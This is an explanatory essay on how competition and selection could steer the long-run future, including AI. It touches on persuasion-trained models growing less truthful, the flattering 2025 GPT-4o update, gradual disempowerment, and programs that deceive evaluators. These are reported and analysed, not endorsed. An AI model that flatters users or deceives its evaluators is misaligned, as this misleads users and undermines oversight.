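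"Disinformation" also has an odd meaning here. GPT-4o judged whether a text contained numbers or quantitative claims that weren't in the source, so it would count a true statistic from elsewhere as disinformation but miss a lie without numbers. El and Zou checked 100 of the judgments by hand and agreed with 88, but that is too few to show whether GPT-4o is accurate enough to measure behaviour that occurs in 2% of texts. If it wrongly flagged one harmless pitch in a hundred, nearly half of the original Llama model's flagged pitches would be false alarms.

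They also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education and income instead of life stories. Populist language and misrepresentation rose again for both models and both methods. Disinformation on social media and encouragement of unsafe behaviour each fell in three of the four cases.

Together, these results suggest that training a model to win over an audience can make it less truthful, and that its developers may not notice because they never asked for it to be less truthful. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model, the task and the audience. El and Zou accept that it might be smaller with real customers, who can punish false claims.

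### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In one widely shared exchange, it enthusiastically praised a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's account, published in early May, shows the same error at several stages. In training, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later concluded that this had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. Before release, the new version did well on standard tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

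This supports Boudry's view that human choice makes AI eager to please, but it also shows why that isn't very reassuring, since the users were choosing for themselves and many of them liked answers that were bad for them. OpenAI, however, had the kind of control over its product that a breeder has. Once people complained, it could withdraw the update within days, and it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

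GPT-4o was harder to withdraw a few months later. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Hendrycks had predicted that people would protect AI systems they felt attached to. But OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

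## Could competition steer the long-run future where almost no one wants it to go?

Competition could take the world somewhere almost no one wants if it stays strong for long enough and nobody can stop or escape it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, in which the world differs greatly and lastingly from what its dominant actors would have chosen beforehand.

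A compromise that fully satisfies nobody still counts as chosen if the dominant actors might have bargained their way to it. Competition that someone set up on purpose, such as an election, doesn't make a future evolutionary either. An evolutionary future isn't necessarily bad. The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the bad case, in which people permanently lose much of what they value because keeping it puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

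Assadi describes two ways in which competition could have permanent effects. Technology might stop changing, so that whatever wins keeps winning. Or competition might change what the actors want, so anyone who later gained the power to choose would choose according to the altered values.

### The spread of farming

Assadi's main historical example is farming. Farmland feeds more people than the same area of hunting ground, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming.

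Early farmers seem to have been less healthy than foragers. In 2022 Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the skeletal heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their genes predicted. Relative to earlier foragers, the first farmers were 3.8 centimetres shorter than expected, which suggests worse food or more disease in childhood. When they allowed more fully for differences in ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 centimetres and could have been due to chance. Tooth decay and signs of infection also became more common in many places. But a disease usually has to last for some time before it marks bone, so marked skeletons may belong to people hardy enough to survive it.

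Farming may not have saved work. The economist Samuel Bowles estimated in 2011 that the first cereal farmers got no more calories from an hour's labour than foragers did. He suggested that farming spread partly because it helped populations grow and fight.

A small difference in growth rates can greatly change the balance between two populations over many generations. If the number of farmers grows by 0.1% a year and the number of foragers by 0.01%, nobody would notice the difference in a lifetime, but after 2,000 years the ratio of farmers to foragers would be six times what it was at the start. Settled mothers could have children closer together, so a farming population could outgrow its neighbours even if more of its members were ill.

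Migrants brought farming to most of Europe. Ancient DNA shows that Europe's early farmers descended mainly from people who came from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, and that they mixed with local foragers to varying degrees. In the Middle East, several genetically distinct groups of foragers took up farming where they already lived. Only the European case is clearly selection between groups, because one population largely replaced another there.

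Assadi thinks that most people would have rejected farming if they had been able to choose for everyone. That is a guess, since they may have cared more about having a large family or a permanent home than about their health. People also took up farming through many small choices. A family that planted some barley might eat better that winter, and its great-grandchildren would have to keep planting because there were too many of them to live on the local game. Farming shows that a way of life can spread while making people less healthy, but it is weaker evidence that a way of life can spread against people's wishes.

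In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe said that the typical person's health and welfare probably fell between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution. But modern medicine would hardly exist without farming, so farming's overall effect on welfare may look different if the period since the Industrial Revolution is included.

### Dafoe's explanation

Dafoe explains such changes by arguing that people choose freely at small scales, while military and economic competition narrows the possible outcomes at large ones. He named this theory military-economic adaptationism in 2015 and meant it to resolve a dispute about whether technology controls history. Some scholars had written as though it did, but critics who studied particular inventions found that people had pursued rival ideas, hit dead ends, and made decisions that could have gone the other way. The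 bicycle, for example, could have looked different.

Dafoe thinks both sides can be right, because a historian who studies one workshop over ten years and one who studies the whole world over a thousand are looking at different things. He told 80,000 Hours that technology merely opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a new weapon until another group gains an advantage by using it. The first group then has to adopt the weapon too or risk losing its resources.

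Japan illustrates both parts of the theory. From the 1630s its rulers kept out most foreigners and fought few wars, and its guns fell behind Europe's. This did little harm for two centuries, but when American warships arrived in 1853, Japan couldn't keep them out. By 1905 it had rebuilt its forces well enough to defeat Russia.

*Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) examines what drove military technology over almost 10,000 years. The team recorded which technologies 373 societies had, from a list of 46 that included types of armour and fortification. World population, closeness to the Silk Routes across Eurasia, ironworking and horse riding strongly predicted change in military technology. A society's own population, territory and form of government played no major role.

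This fits Dafoe's view that a state's surroundings matter more than its own character in deciding which weapons it ends up with. It would also fit a world where ideas simply spread. One of the theories that Turchin and colleagues set out to test is an equation for the growth of technology,

*dT*/*dt* = *k* × *N* × *T*

where *T* is the level of technology, *N* is world population and *k* is a constant. More people have more ideas, and more existing techniques give them more to build on. Nobody has to lose a war for that to happen. Weapons are also where one would expect competition to matter most, so the study is a poor guide to what happens to religion or family life.

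*Technological Change and the International System* comes closer to testing competition itself, using more than 90,000 observations of how fast countries took up twenty key technologies over two centuries. Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad found that countries adopted technology faster when power was spread among more states. That supports Dafoe's mechanism, but citizens may still want the railways their government builds sooner because it fears its neighbours.

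The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, went further in a 2025 essay, *The Future of AI Is Already Written*. They argued that people barely control the order in which they discover technologies, and that full automation is coming whatever anyone prefers. Their business would benefit if that were true. Almost any practice that spread looks inevitable in hindsight, and Bagg makes a similar objection to Darwinian explanations in general.

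### Minds without anything to live for

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines a time when people can scan a brain and run it as software, which he calls uploading. Uploads then start to outsource parts of their thinking. An upload does not need to know arithmetic if it can rent an arithmetic module, and it may not even need to make its own decisions. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves gradually lose ground to more efficient rivals. Eventually, only modules may remain, linked together in ways that produce enormous wealth but no consciousness, so nobody is there to enjoy it.

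In his other scenario, minds stay conscious but lose their pleasures. If the fittest workers do only dull, repetitive tasks, selection removes humour, love, games and art.

Uploads would evolve far faster than people because they could copy themselves immediately. If an upload and its copies doubled in number every week, they would outnumber today's human population after 33 weeks. No economy grows that fast, so unless something limited copying, income per head would fall until a copy could barely pay for its own computing.

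One might expect minds that value leisure to pay for it out of their own earnings. Bostrom gives three reasons why that might not protect them:

- Richer rivals could rob them, or get governments to pass laws against their interests.
- Their values could change over time, or their descendants could have different ones.
- Many people may want such minds to exist in the distant future, but each can free-ride on the others.

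Even if property rights held, minds that value leisure might survive only as a shrinking fraction of the population. A single country couldn't easily fix this, because if it taxed outsourcing to protect conscious minds, countries without the tax would outgrow it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, could control the process, though he admits that a singleton might be oppressive and permanent.

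The scenario depends on play and consciousness giving no competitive advantage to those who have them. Humour and dancing may have evolved partly to advertise a healthy mind, as a peacock's tail advertises a healthy body. Bostrom doubts that this function would preserve these behaviours. Uploads needn't attract mates, an auditor could check a mind's abilities more efficiently, and some displays are pure waste, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed their wealth. But nobody knows whether something could do all of a person's work without being conscious. Bostrom argues only against being confident that evolution will go well, and doesn't predict either outcome.

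### Settlers who never stop to build

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson modelled how settlers might spread between the stars. In his model, selection is strong at the frontier because the settlers who arrive first are the ancestors of those who go further.

Suppose usable stars are 10 light years apart and all ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light. One kind of settler spends 400 years building a pleasant civilisation before sending out new ships, and the other spends only 25. The leisurely settlers advance one star every 500 years and the hurried ones every 125, so the hurried ones reach each new star first. After 10,000 years the hurried settlers are 800 light years out, and everyone at the frontier descends from them, whatever most people at home wanted. Hanson titled his paper "Burning the Cosmic Commons" because such settlers might use up whatever they found in order to move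 on.

His model is better at explaining who settles the stars than what they do later. Once the frontier has passed, settlers have no empty stars nearby to race for, and they could start building if they hadn't already used up the resources they would need.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, involves neither uploads nor starships. It argues that people could lose control through many ordinary decisions to use AI, without any AI system plotting against them:

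1. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI takes over these roles bit by bit, under the same competitive pressure that Hendrycks described.
3. People can still vote and protest, but a strike no longer worries an employer who doesn't need the strikers.
4. Losses in one area make others worse. A company that depends less on people may, for example, use its wealth to influence the state that was supposed to regulate it.

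States that live off oil offer a partial comparison, because a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. *The Intelligence Curse*, also published in 2025, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, develops this comparison. Norway, however, stayed democratic after becoming rich from oil, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil.

In a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that people would lose control in this way if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what it was meant to do. People could then ask their own systems for advice and notice the danger in time. This is a good reply for someone who owns shares or has a vote that still counts, but it's less convincing where the problem is competition, because AI systems that serve individuals faithfully can still leave everyone with a result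 they don't want. For example, an honest AI adviser might correctly tell a factory owner that her rivals are automating and that she will go bankrupt if she doesn't.

The speed of this process is very uncertain. Markets often take decades to remove inefficient firms, which would leave time to change the rules.

### Assadi's lower bound

Assadi argues that avoiding an evolutionary future would require at least one of three things: a world government, strong coordination among many independent actors, or a defensive advantage so strong that groups can safely ignore their rivals. Before ships could reach them, hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands had something like the last of these. If competition is decisive whenever all three are missing, then

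P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Suppose someone gives a world government a 50% chance, strong coordination a 40% chance if there isn't one, and a strong defensive advantage a 50% chance if there is neither. The chance that competition steers the future is then at least 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%. It could be higher because a world government, for example, might exist and still fail to steer the future.

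The 15% bound assumes that competition would be decisive without the three safeguards. If there is only a 60% chance of that, the bound drops to 9%. Assadi also leaves out futures in which humanity first dies out or loses power to uncontrolled AI. A 20% chance of such a future would lower the bound from 15% to 12%.

The calculation is most useful against people who dismiss the idea. Someone who thinks the safeguards are equally likely to work would have to give each one about a 79% chance to get the overall probability below 1%. It's hard to justify that much confidence about politics and technology that don't exist yet.

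The safeguards also have to last. A world government with a 0.1% chance of collapsing each century has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving for a million years.

Coordination could become easier if AI systems could show one another their code or enforce treaties, but technology may also help cheaters. Assadi cites a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote deceptive software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. The winning program looked honest but could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a real warhead.

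How well a group can defend itself may depend on how much both sides spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that in simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, more spending on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. Suppose a program has ten flaws, both sides are equally likely to find each one, and an attack needs a flaw that the defender has missed. If each side has a 1% chance of finding a given flaw, the attacker has about a 9% chance of success. If more spending raises each side's chance of finding a flaw to 50%, the attacker's chance of success rises to 94%, but at 99% it falls back to about 9%. It falls only because the defender keeps searching, so a group that wanted to ignore its rivals would still have to pay for its defences.

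### Why selection may stay weak

Selection among societies looks weak now. Rich countries can keep habits that don't help them compete. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. Constitutions and religions also last for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage.

Rapid change weakens selection among societies, as it does among firms. If a practice makes a society grow 1% a year faster than its rivals, the practice takes about 920 years to spread from 1% of the world to 99%. If a new technology changes which practices are advantageous after only 50 years, the practice will have reached just 1.6%.

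Assadi replies that wealth and rapid change may not last. At 2% growth a year, an economy would be about 10⁸⁶ times larger after 10,000 years, and the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Output growth must therefore slow eventually, and population could then catch up with output. Technology might also stop changing, which would give selection time to work. Hanson has argued since 2024 that weak selection is dangerous too, because cultures can drift into harmful habits when nothing weeds them out. A future without strong competition could therefore also be one that nobody chose.

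AI could make deliberate choices last longer. People die and their successors disagree with them, but software can make exact copies of itself and restore an earlier version if its goals drift. William MacAskill argued in 2025 that advanced AI could let decisions made this century shape the very distant future. If a group gave such systems its values before competition changed those values, they might last indefinitely.

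This would protect a civilisation's values from drift, but rivals could still reduce its share of the world's resources to almost nothing. The civilisation would also have to check that its guardians held its values, which is difficult if selection rewards deceiving evaluators, as it does in Harris's 2026 model of self-designing programs.

### Competing first and spending later

Carl Shulman in 2012 and Paul Christiano in 2013 made a more hopeful argument. An actor that cares about the distant future has a reason to compete as hard as anyone else now, whatever it eventually wants. It can work, save and expand as much as its most ruthless rivals, then use its resources for art or happiness once it is safe. If everyone did this, competition would select for patience but wouldn't favour one set of long-term goals over another. The economic models of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley give this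 some support. In these models, among investors with equally accurate beliefs, the most patient end up with the wealth.

The argument is strongest if keeping one's values costs almost nothing. Suppose a patient actor and a pure competitor start with equal wealth, but the patient actor bears some extra cost because of its values. The table gives the patient actor's share of their combined wealth.

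| Cost of keeping its values | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10% of its wealth, paid once** | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| **Growth lower by 0.001 points a year** | 50% | 49.8% | 47.5% |
| **Growth lower by 0.1 points a year** | 47.5% | 27% | 0.005% |
| **Growth lower by 1 point a year** | 27% | 0.005% | practically zero |

A one-off loss of resources barely matters in a long competition, but a small permanent disadvantage is eventually ruinous. Storing a description of its goals and checking it for errors could take an advanced civilisation very few resources. Some values are a much greater disadvantage because they limit how one competes. A composer can put off a symphony until the war is over, but someone who refuses to torture prisoners has to refuse during the war. Honesty, mercy and time with one's children can't all be postponed until the end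 of a contest that may last thousands of years.

A small disadvantage may matter less in expansion through space, because growth there depends on distance rather than compounding. A settler who travels 0.1% more slowly than a rival, in a different direction, still reaches 99.7% as much space. But if both head for the same stars, the rival reaches them all first.

The patient actor also needs the competition to end, because otherwise it will go on competing forever and behave no differently from a rival whose only goal is to compete. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, which would protect each group from the others but not from rivals inside it. Shulman and Christiano's argument therefore gives good reason to think that some values could survive, particularly those about what to do with resources in the end, but much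 less reason to think that values about how to live in the meantime could.

### Would an unchosen future be a bad one?

An unchosen future could still be good. Nobody planned the Industrial Revolution as a whole, and most people alive today are richer, healthier and better educated than nearly all of their ancestors. But Assadi points out that being good and succeeding in competition are different properties, and that it would be strange if they always went together. Value erosion can happen even in a future that has some value, if that future falls far short of what was possible.

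Bostrom adds that the long rise of intelligent life is weak evidence that evolution tends to go well. If life died out early on 999 planets in every 1,000, observers would still find themselves on one where it hadn't.

Writers who imagine the same future can also disagree about how good it would be. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world of uploads that work most of the time for pay only slightly above their running costs, and he likes much about it. Bryan Caplan and Scott Alexander challenged his picture.

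A chosen future could be terrible too. On Assadi's definition, humanity would have chosen its future even if a single group had decided which goals to give the AI systems in charge and everyone else hated the decision.

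## What has brought competing levels into line, and at what cost?

Competing levels have aligned where members of a group could gain little by harming it. Bodies and insect colonies limit how much their parts can compete, while villages and treaties rely on inspections and penalties. These remedies take effort, can protect insiders while harming outsiders, and often leave groups free to fight each other.

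### How bodies and colonies limit competition

In 1995 the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank published a simple model of the problem. Each member of a group spends part of its effort on grabbing resources from the others. Its success is

*w* = (*z*ᵢ / *z*) × (1 − *z*)

where *z*ᵢ is the fraction of effort it spends on grabbing and *z* is the group's average. The first term is the member's share of what the group produces, and the second is how much the group produces. If *r* is relatedness, as in Hamilton's rule, selection settles at *z* = 1 − *r*. When *r* is 0.25, three quarters of all effort goes into grabbing.

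Two changes can remove the conflict. If relatedness, *r*, is 1, as among genetically identical cells, a member that grabs a larger share takes it from its own copies. Or if something fixes every member's share, a member can do better only by making the group more productive, so grabbing gains it nothing, even among non-relatives. Frank calls this the repression of competition. He also found that policing spreads when *r* < 1 − *c*, where *c* is the fraction of its share that a member gives up to police fully. Distant relatives have more reason to police than close ones because they have more grabbing to stop.

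Most animals start life as a single cell, which keeps *r* near 1. Suppose a tenth of a body's cells are cheats. If the body reproduced by shedding lumps of 100 cells, a typical lump would contain about ten cheats. If it reproduces through single cells, one new body in ten consists entirely of cheats and the other nine have none. The variance between bodies is 100 times as large as it would be with lumps, so selection between bodies can remove the cheats. The drawback is that every new body starts out tiny and vulnerable.

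Early in development, many animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm, so a cheating skin cell cannot pass its genes to the next generation.

Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each of a gene's two copies an even chance of being passed on. Some genes get more than their share, such as mouse variants that are overrepresented in sperm. In 1971 Egbert Leigh compared the rest of the genome to a parliament that stops such genes. If such a gene makes its carriers less fertile, a mutation elsewhere in the genome that suppresses it tends to spread.

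Honeybee workers police each other by eating eggs that other workers lay. Workers can't mate, but their unfertilised eggs develop into males. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to the queen's son. If the queen has mated with twelve males, it averages about 0.15 to another worker's son. Each worker therefore does best if she lays eggs and no other worker does. Only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared ten species of bees and wasps in 2006 and found that fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective. Workers didn't hold back more where they were more closely related, so enforcement probably explains much of their restraint.

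Bodies don't suppress all internal competition. Wilson points out that the immune system relies on highly coordinated selection among cells. Immune cells that bind best to an invader multiply fastest, which helps the whole body.

### An experiment with groups of bacteria

Katrin Hammerschmidt, Caroline Rose, Benjamin Kerr and Paul Rainey (2014) used *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to test whether groups of bacteria could begin to evolve as units. In a still tube of broth, mutants that produce a kind of glue form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Cells that stop making glue grow faster within the mat, but the mat collapses if they become too common.

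The researchers treated each mat as a group. When one failed, they replaced it with descendants of a surviving mat, and they compared two ways of reproducing:

1. In one treatment, the cheats acted as seeds. The researchers used glueless cells from each mat to start the next, and a new mat formed only when some of their descendants mutated back to making glue.
2. In the other, they removed the cheats and started each new mat from glue-making cells.

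When cheats seeded new mats, the mats became better at producing daughter mats, but their cells grew less well. One line also evolved a genetic switch between the two types of cell. Neither change appeared when the researchers removed the cheats. Using the cheats for the group's reproduction therefore worked better than removing them.

The researchers supplied the life cycle and decided when a group had died, so the experiment doesn't show how often such conditions arise in nature. In 2020, Rose and colleagues mixed seed cells from different mats before starting new mats. Selection then favoured fast-growing cells at the expense of the groups.

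### Rules for shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 said that nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who imposed the fines kept half of each one, so he had a reason to look for violators.

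In 1990 Ostrom published eight principles she had found in lasting arrangements. David Sloan Wilson, Ostrom and Michael Cox argued in 2013 that these principles should help almost any group that needs to cooperate, because they limit what members can gain at each other's expense.

| Principle | How it limits cheating or exposes it |
|---|---|
| **Clear boundaries** | outsiders can't take what members save |
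| **Benefits in proportion to costs, and rules that suit local conditions** | members can't live off other people's work |
| **Users help make the rules** | a powerful few can't easily write rules for themselves |
| **Monitoring by users or people answerable to them** | neighbours can see who cheats |
| **Penalties that rise with repeated offences** | cheating stops paying, but an honest mistake costs little |
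| **Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes** | accusations are less likely to lead to revenge |
| **Outside authorities respect the group's right to organise** | members can't get round the rules by going to the state |
| **Larger systems consist of nested groups** | groups face limits on harming each other |

Reviews of case studies mostly support the principles. Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás examined 91 studies in 2010 and found good support, though they recommended splitting three principles into more precise parts. Jacopo Baggio and colleagues (2016) analysed 69 cases and found that the importance of some principles depended on the resource. Membership boundaries mattered more for resources that move, such as fish, and monitoring for those that don't, such as forests. Fair proportions and suitable local rules mattered for all resources.

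Researchers didn't assign these rules to villages at random, and people who already trust each other may find it easier both to agree on rules and to protect a pasture. Clear boundaries can also harm the people they exclude, such as outsiders who bought land in Törbel but didn't get the right to use the shared pasture.

### A treaty that made joining pay

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country eventually joined, and production of the gases it controls fell by about 99%. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

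Several features of the Montreal Protocol made compliance attractive. Members couldn't trade CFCs with countries that stayed out. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change. The treaty took effect only once countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had joined, so early members didn't risk acting alone.

The economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade ban made countries want to join if enough others did. Suppose staying out saves a country $10 million a year but costs it $0.2 million in lost trade for each member. Staying out still pays when there are 30 members, but not when there are more than 50.

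The problem was also easier than most. The US government estimated at the time that cutting CFCs would bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if it acted alone, at a cost of $21 billion. A few companies made most CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, expected to sell substitutes, so the treaty helped some producers too.

Atmospheric measurements can also reveal cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. But many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with other gases that warm the climate, and governments needed another agreement in 2016 to limit those.

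### Verification and audits for AI

An agreement on AI would be harder to check. Large data centres are easy to find because they use so much electricity, but outsiders can't easily tell what the chips inside are computing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the model being trained, so that inspectors could check whether a developer had reported its work truthfully. Governments would have to track the chips, and companies would have to trust inspectors with valuable secrets. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so members of an agreement could refuse to sell them to countries outside it, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade.

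Auditors also need a reason to report bad news. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

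AI evaluation in 2026 is closer to the old Gujarat system, since companies choose their evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that it is funded in part by Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of Open Philanthropy works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years as an evaluator. None of this shows that an evaluator has hidden anything. Random assignment and payment from a common fund would address much of the concern, though few groups yet have the skills to qualify.

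### Liability and disclosure

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argues that AI companies already have good reasons to be careful. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he says that a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge product-liability claims and that customers already avoid unpredictable models.

Liability has the same limit here as for the toymaker that would go bankrupt before paying all its claims. If a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $50 trillion disaster, its own expected loss is only $5 billion, so it would refuse to spend $10 billion on a precaution that removed the risk. Pressure from customers also gives only partial protection, because a system can harm people who never bought it. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which cover software, apply from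 December 2026, but they don't solve the problem of defendants too bankrupt to pay.

Disclosure can reveal danger before anyone has to sue. It also helps with pacing, which Fudenberg and Koh found easier to sustain when rivals can quickly see each other's internal progress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report serious incidents and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, which is little to a company that earns billions. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would impose similar duties.

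Reporting duties depend on clear definitions. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI didn't report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, partly because of uncertainty about what the European law covers. Reports to a regulator also don't help rivals trust each other unless the regulator shares some of what it learns.

### Antitrust law

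Competing companies that agree to slow down together risk violating the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protection for joint research covers such agreements only partly.

The suspicion is reasonable. Development has no direct cost in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but real companies spend billions on training, so a joint slowdown could save them money even if there were no danger.

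In September 2026 Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust rules for certain safety conversations. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's policy chief said his company saw no need for a waiver to cover its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

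Sharing safety information is different from agreeing on how fast to develop AI, though. In 2014 American regulators said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for sharing information about vulnerabilities, but says it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. A proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect companies that share information about cyber and biological threats or loss of control. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* cites a report that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. As described, the proposal wouldn't clearly permit companies to slow down together.

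The law's limits are also uncertain because in December 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. It hadn't replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

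Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* shows that lawyers are divided over how competition law applies to AI companies that want to slow down. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argues that the law already protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, rather than about safety procedures that happen to take time.

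Clubic also gives a good reason to keep antitrust law strong. European carmakers worked together on cleaner engines, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. Because competitors who can agree to raise a standard can also use such agreements to hold it down, an exemption from antitrust law should cover specific safety measures and leave the agreement open to inspection. A government that wants a slower pace could instead set it by regulation, which would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate.

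### Do these remedies protect incumbents?

Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who both warned in 2026 that government intervention might mainly protect established companies and their profits.

Doctorow and Horowitz approach concentrated corporate power from different directions. Doctorow's 2026 book dismisses catastrophic AI risk as at best a distraction and at worst marketing, according to the review *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*. On his blog, Pluralistic (2025), he argues that governments should stop companies from growing powerful enough to capture their regulators. Horowitz defends open models, which anyone can download and run. In the podcast *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), he discusses what would happen if a few labs dominated AI. His firm invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest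 in the question.

The complaint is strongest against rules with high fixed costs. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion but 40% for one earning $50 million. Lawmakers can reduce large companies' advantage by exempting small ones. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This addresses much of the objection on behalf of start-ups, but not the one about open models. Once a company has published a model, it can't withdraw every copy or monitor how people use them, so some safety rules would inevitably restrict open models more than closed ones.

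A danger can be real even if an incumbent gains from measures against it. DuPont stood to gain from the end of CFCs, but the ozone layer still needed protection.

### When competition moves up a level

Cooperation within a group can make fights between groups worse. Wilson illustrates this with Monopoly. In an ordinary game, players try to bankrupt each other. In a tournament where the prize goes to the team that builds the most houses and hotels, teammates cooperate completely but have no reason to help other teams. Argentine ants in California behave similarly. Workers from the same giant colony tolerate each other even when their nests are hundreds of kilometres apart, but workers from different giant colonies kill each other in great numbers where the colonies meet.

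A pacing agreement among American AI companies could have the same weakness. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. If he is right, a slowdown would end the race among the companies but might strengthen the argument for winning the race against China. Merging the companies into a national project would also end their rivalry, but the project would have more computing power than any one of them and a government's military aims. Some proposals would deter countries from racing by threatening to sabotage their data centres, but this might also start a war.

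Government control creates a further danger. In *Locked Down*, Leicht warns that security measures could put AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or unpredictable political appointees. He would divide power over AI between security and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside groups. This arrangement is closer to Ostrom's nested groups than to a single authority, but shared power usually takes longer to use.

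### Would a singleton solve the problem?

Bostrom argues for a singleton on the grounds that it would have no rivals. If just one country protected ways of life that lose out in competition, selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level", and the country, foreseeing this, might even give up its protections in advance.

Bostrom considers two ways of steering evolution. The first is to prevent harmful types of mind from appearing. He rejects this as the main solution because minds can change as they learn and some people already have the wrong preferences. Full prevention might also require a static society that bans experiments. The second is to change which types succeed, for example through taxes, subsidies and limits on what some of them may own. He doesn't want to eliminate every mind without pleasures, since many could be harmless or useful.

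A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a powerful machine, a stable alliance, or even a widely shared moral code that included ways to enforce itself. Bostrom thinks it might interfere very little in people's lives and allow much variety. He suggests that even if nobody deliberately chose a singleton, a long war might produce one, if the winning alliance could bind its members permanently. Choosing one earlier would avoid that war.

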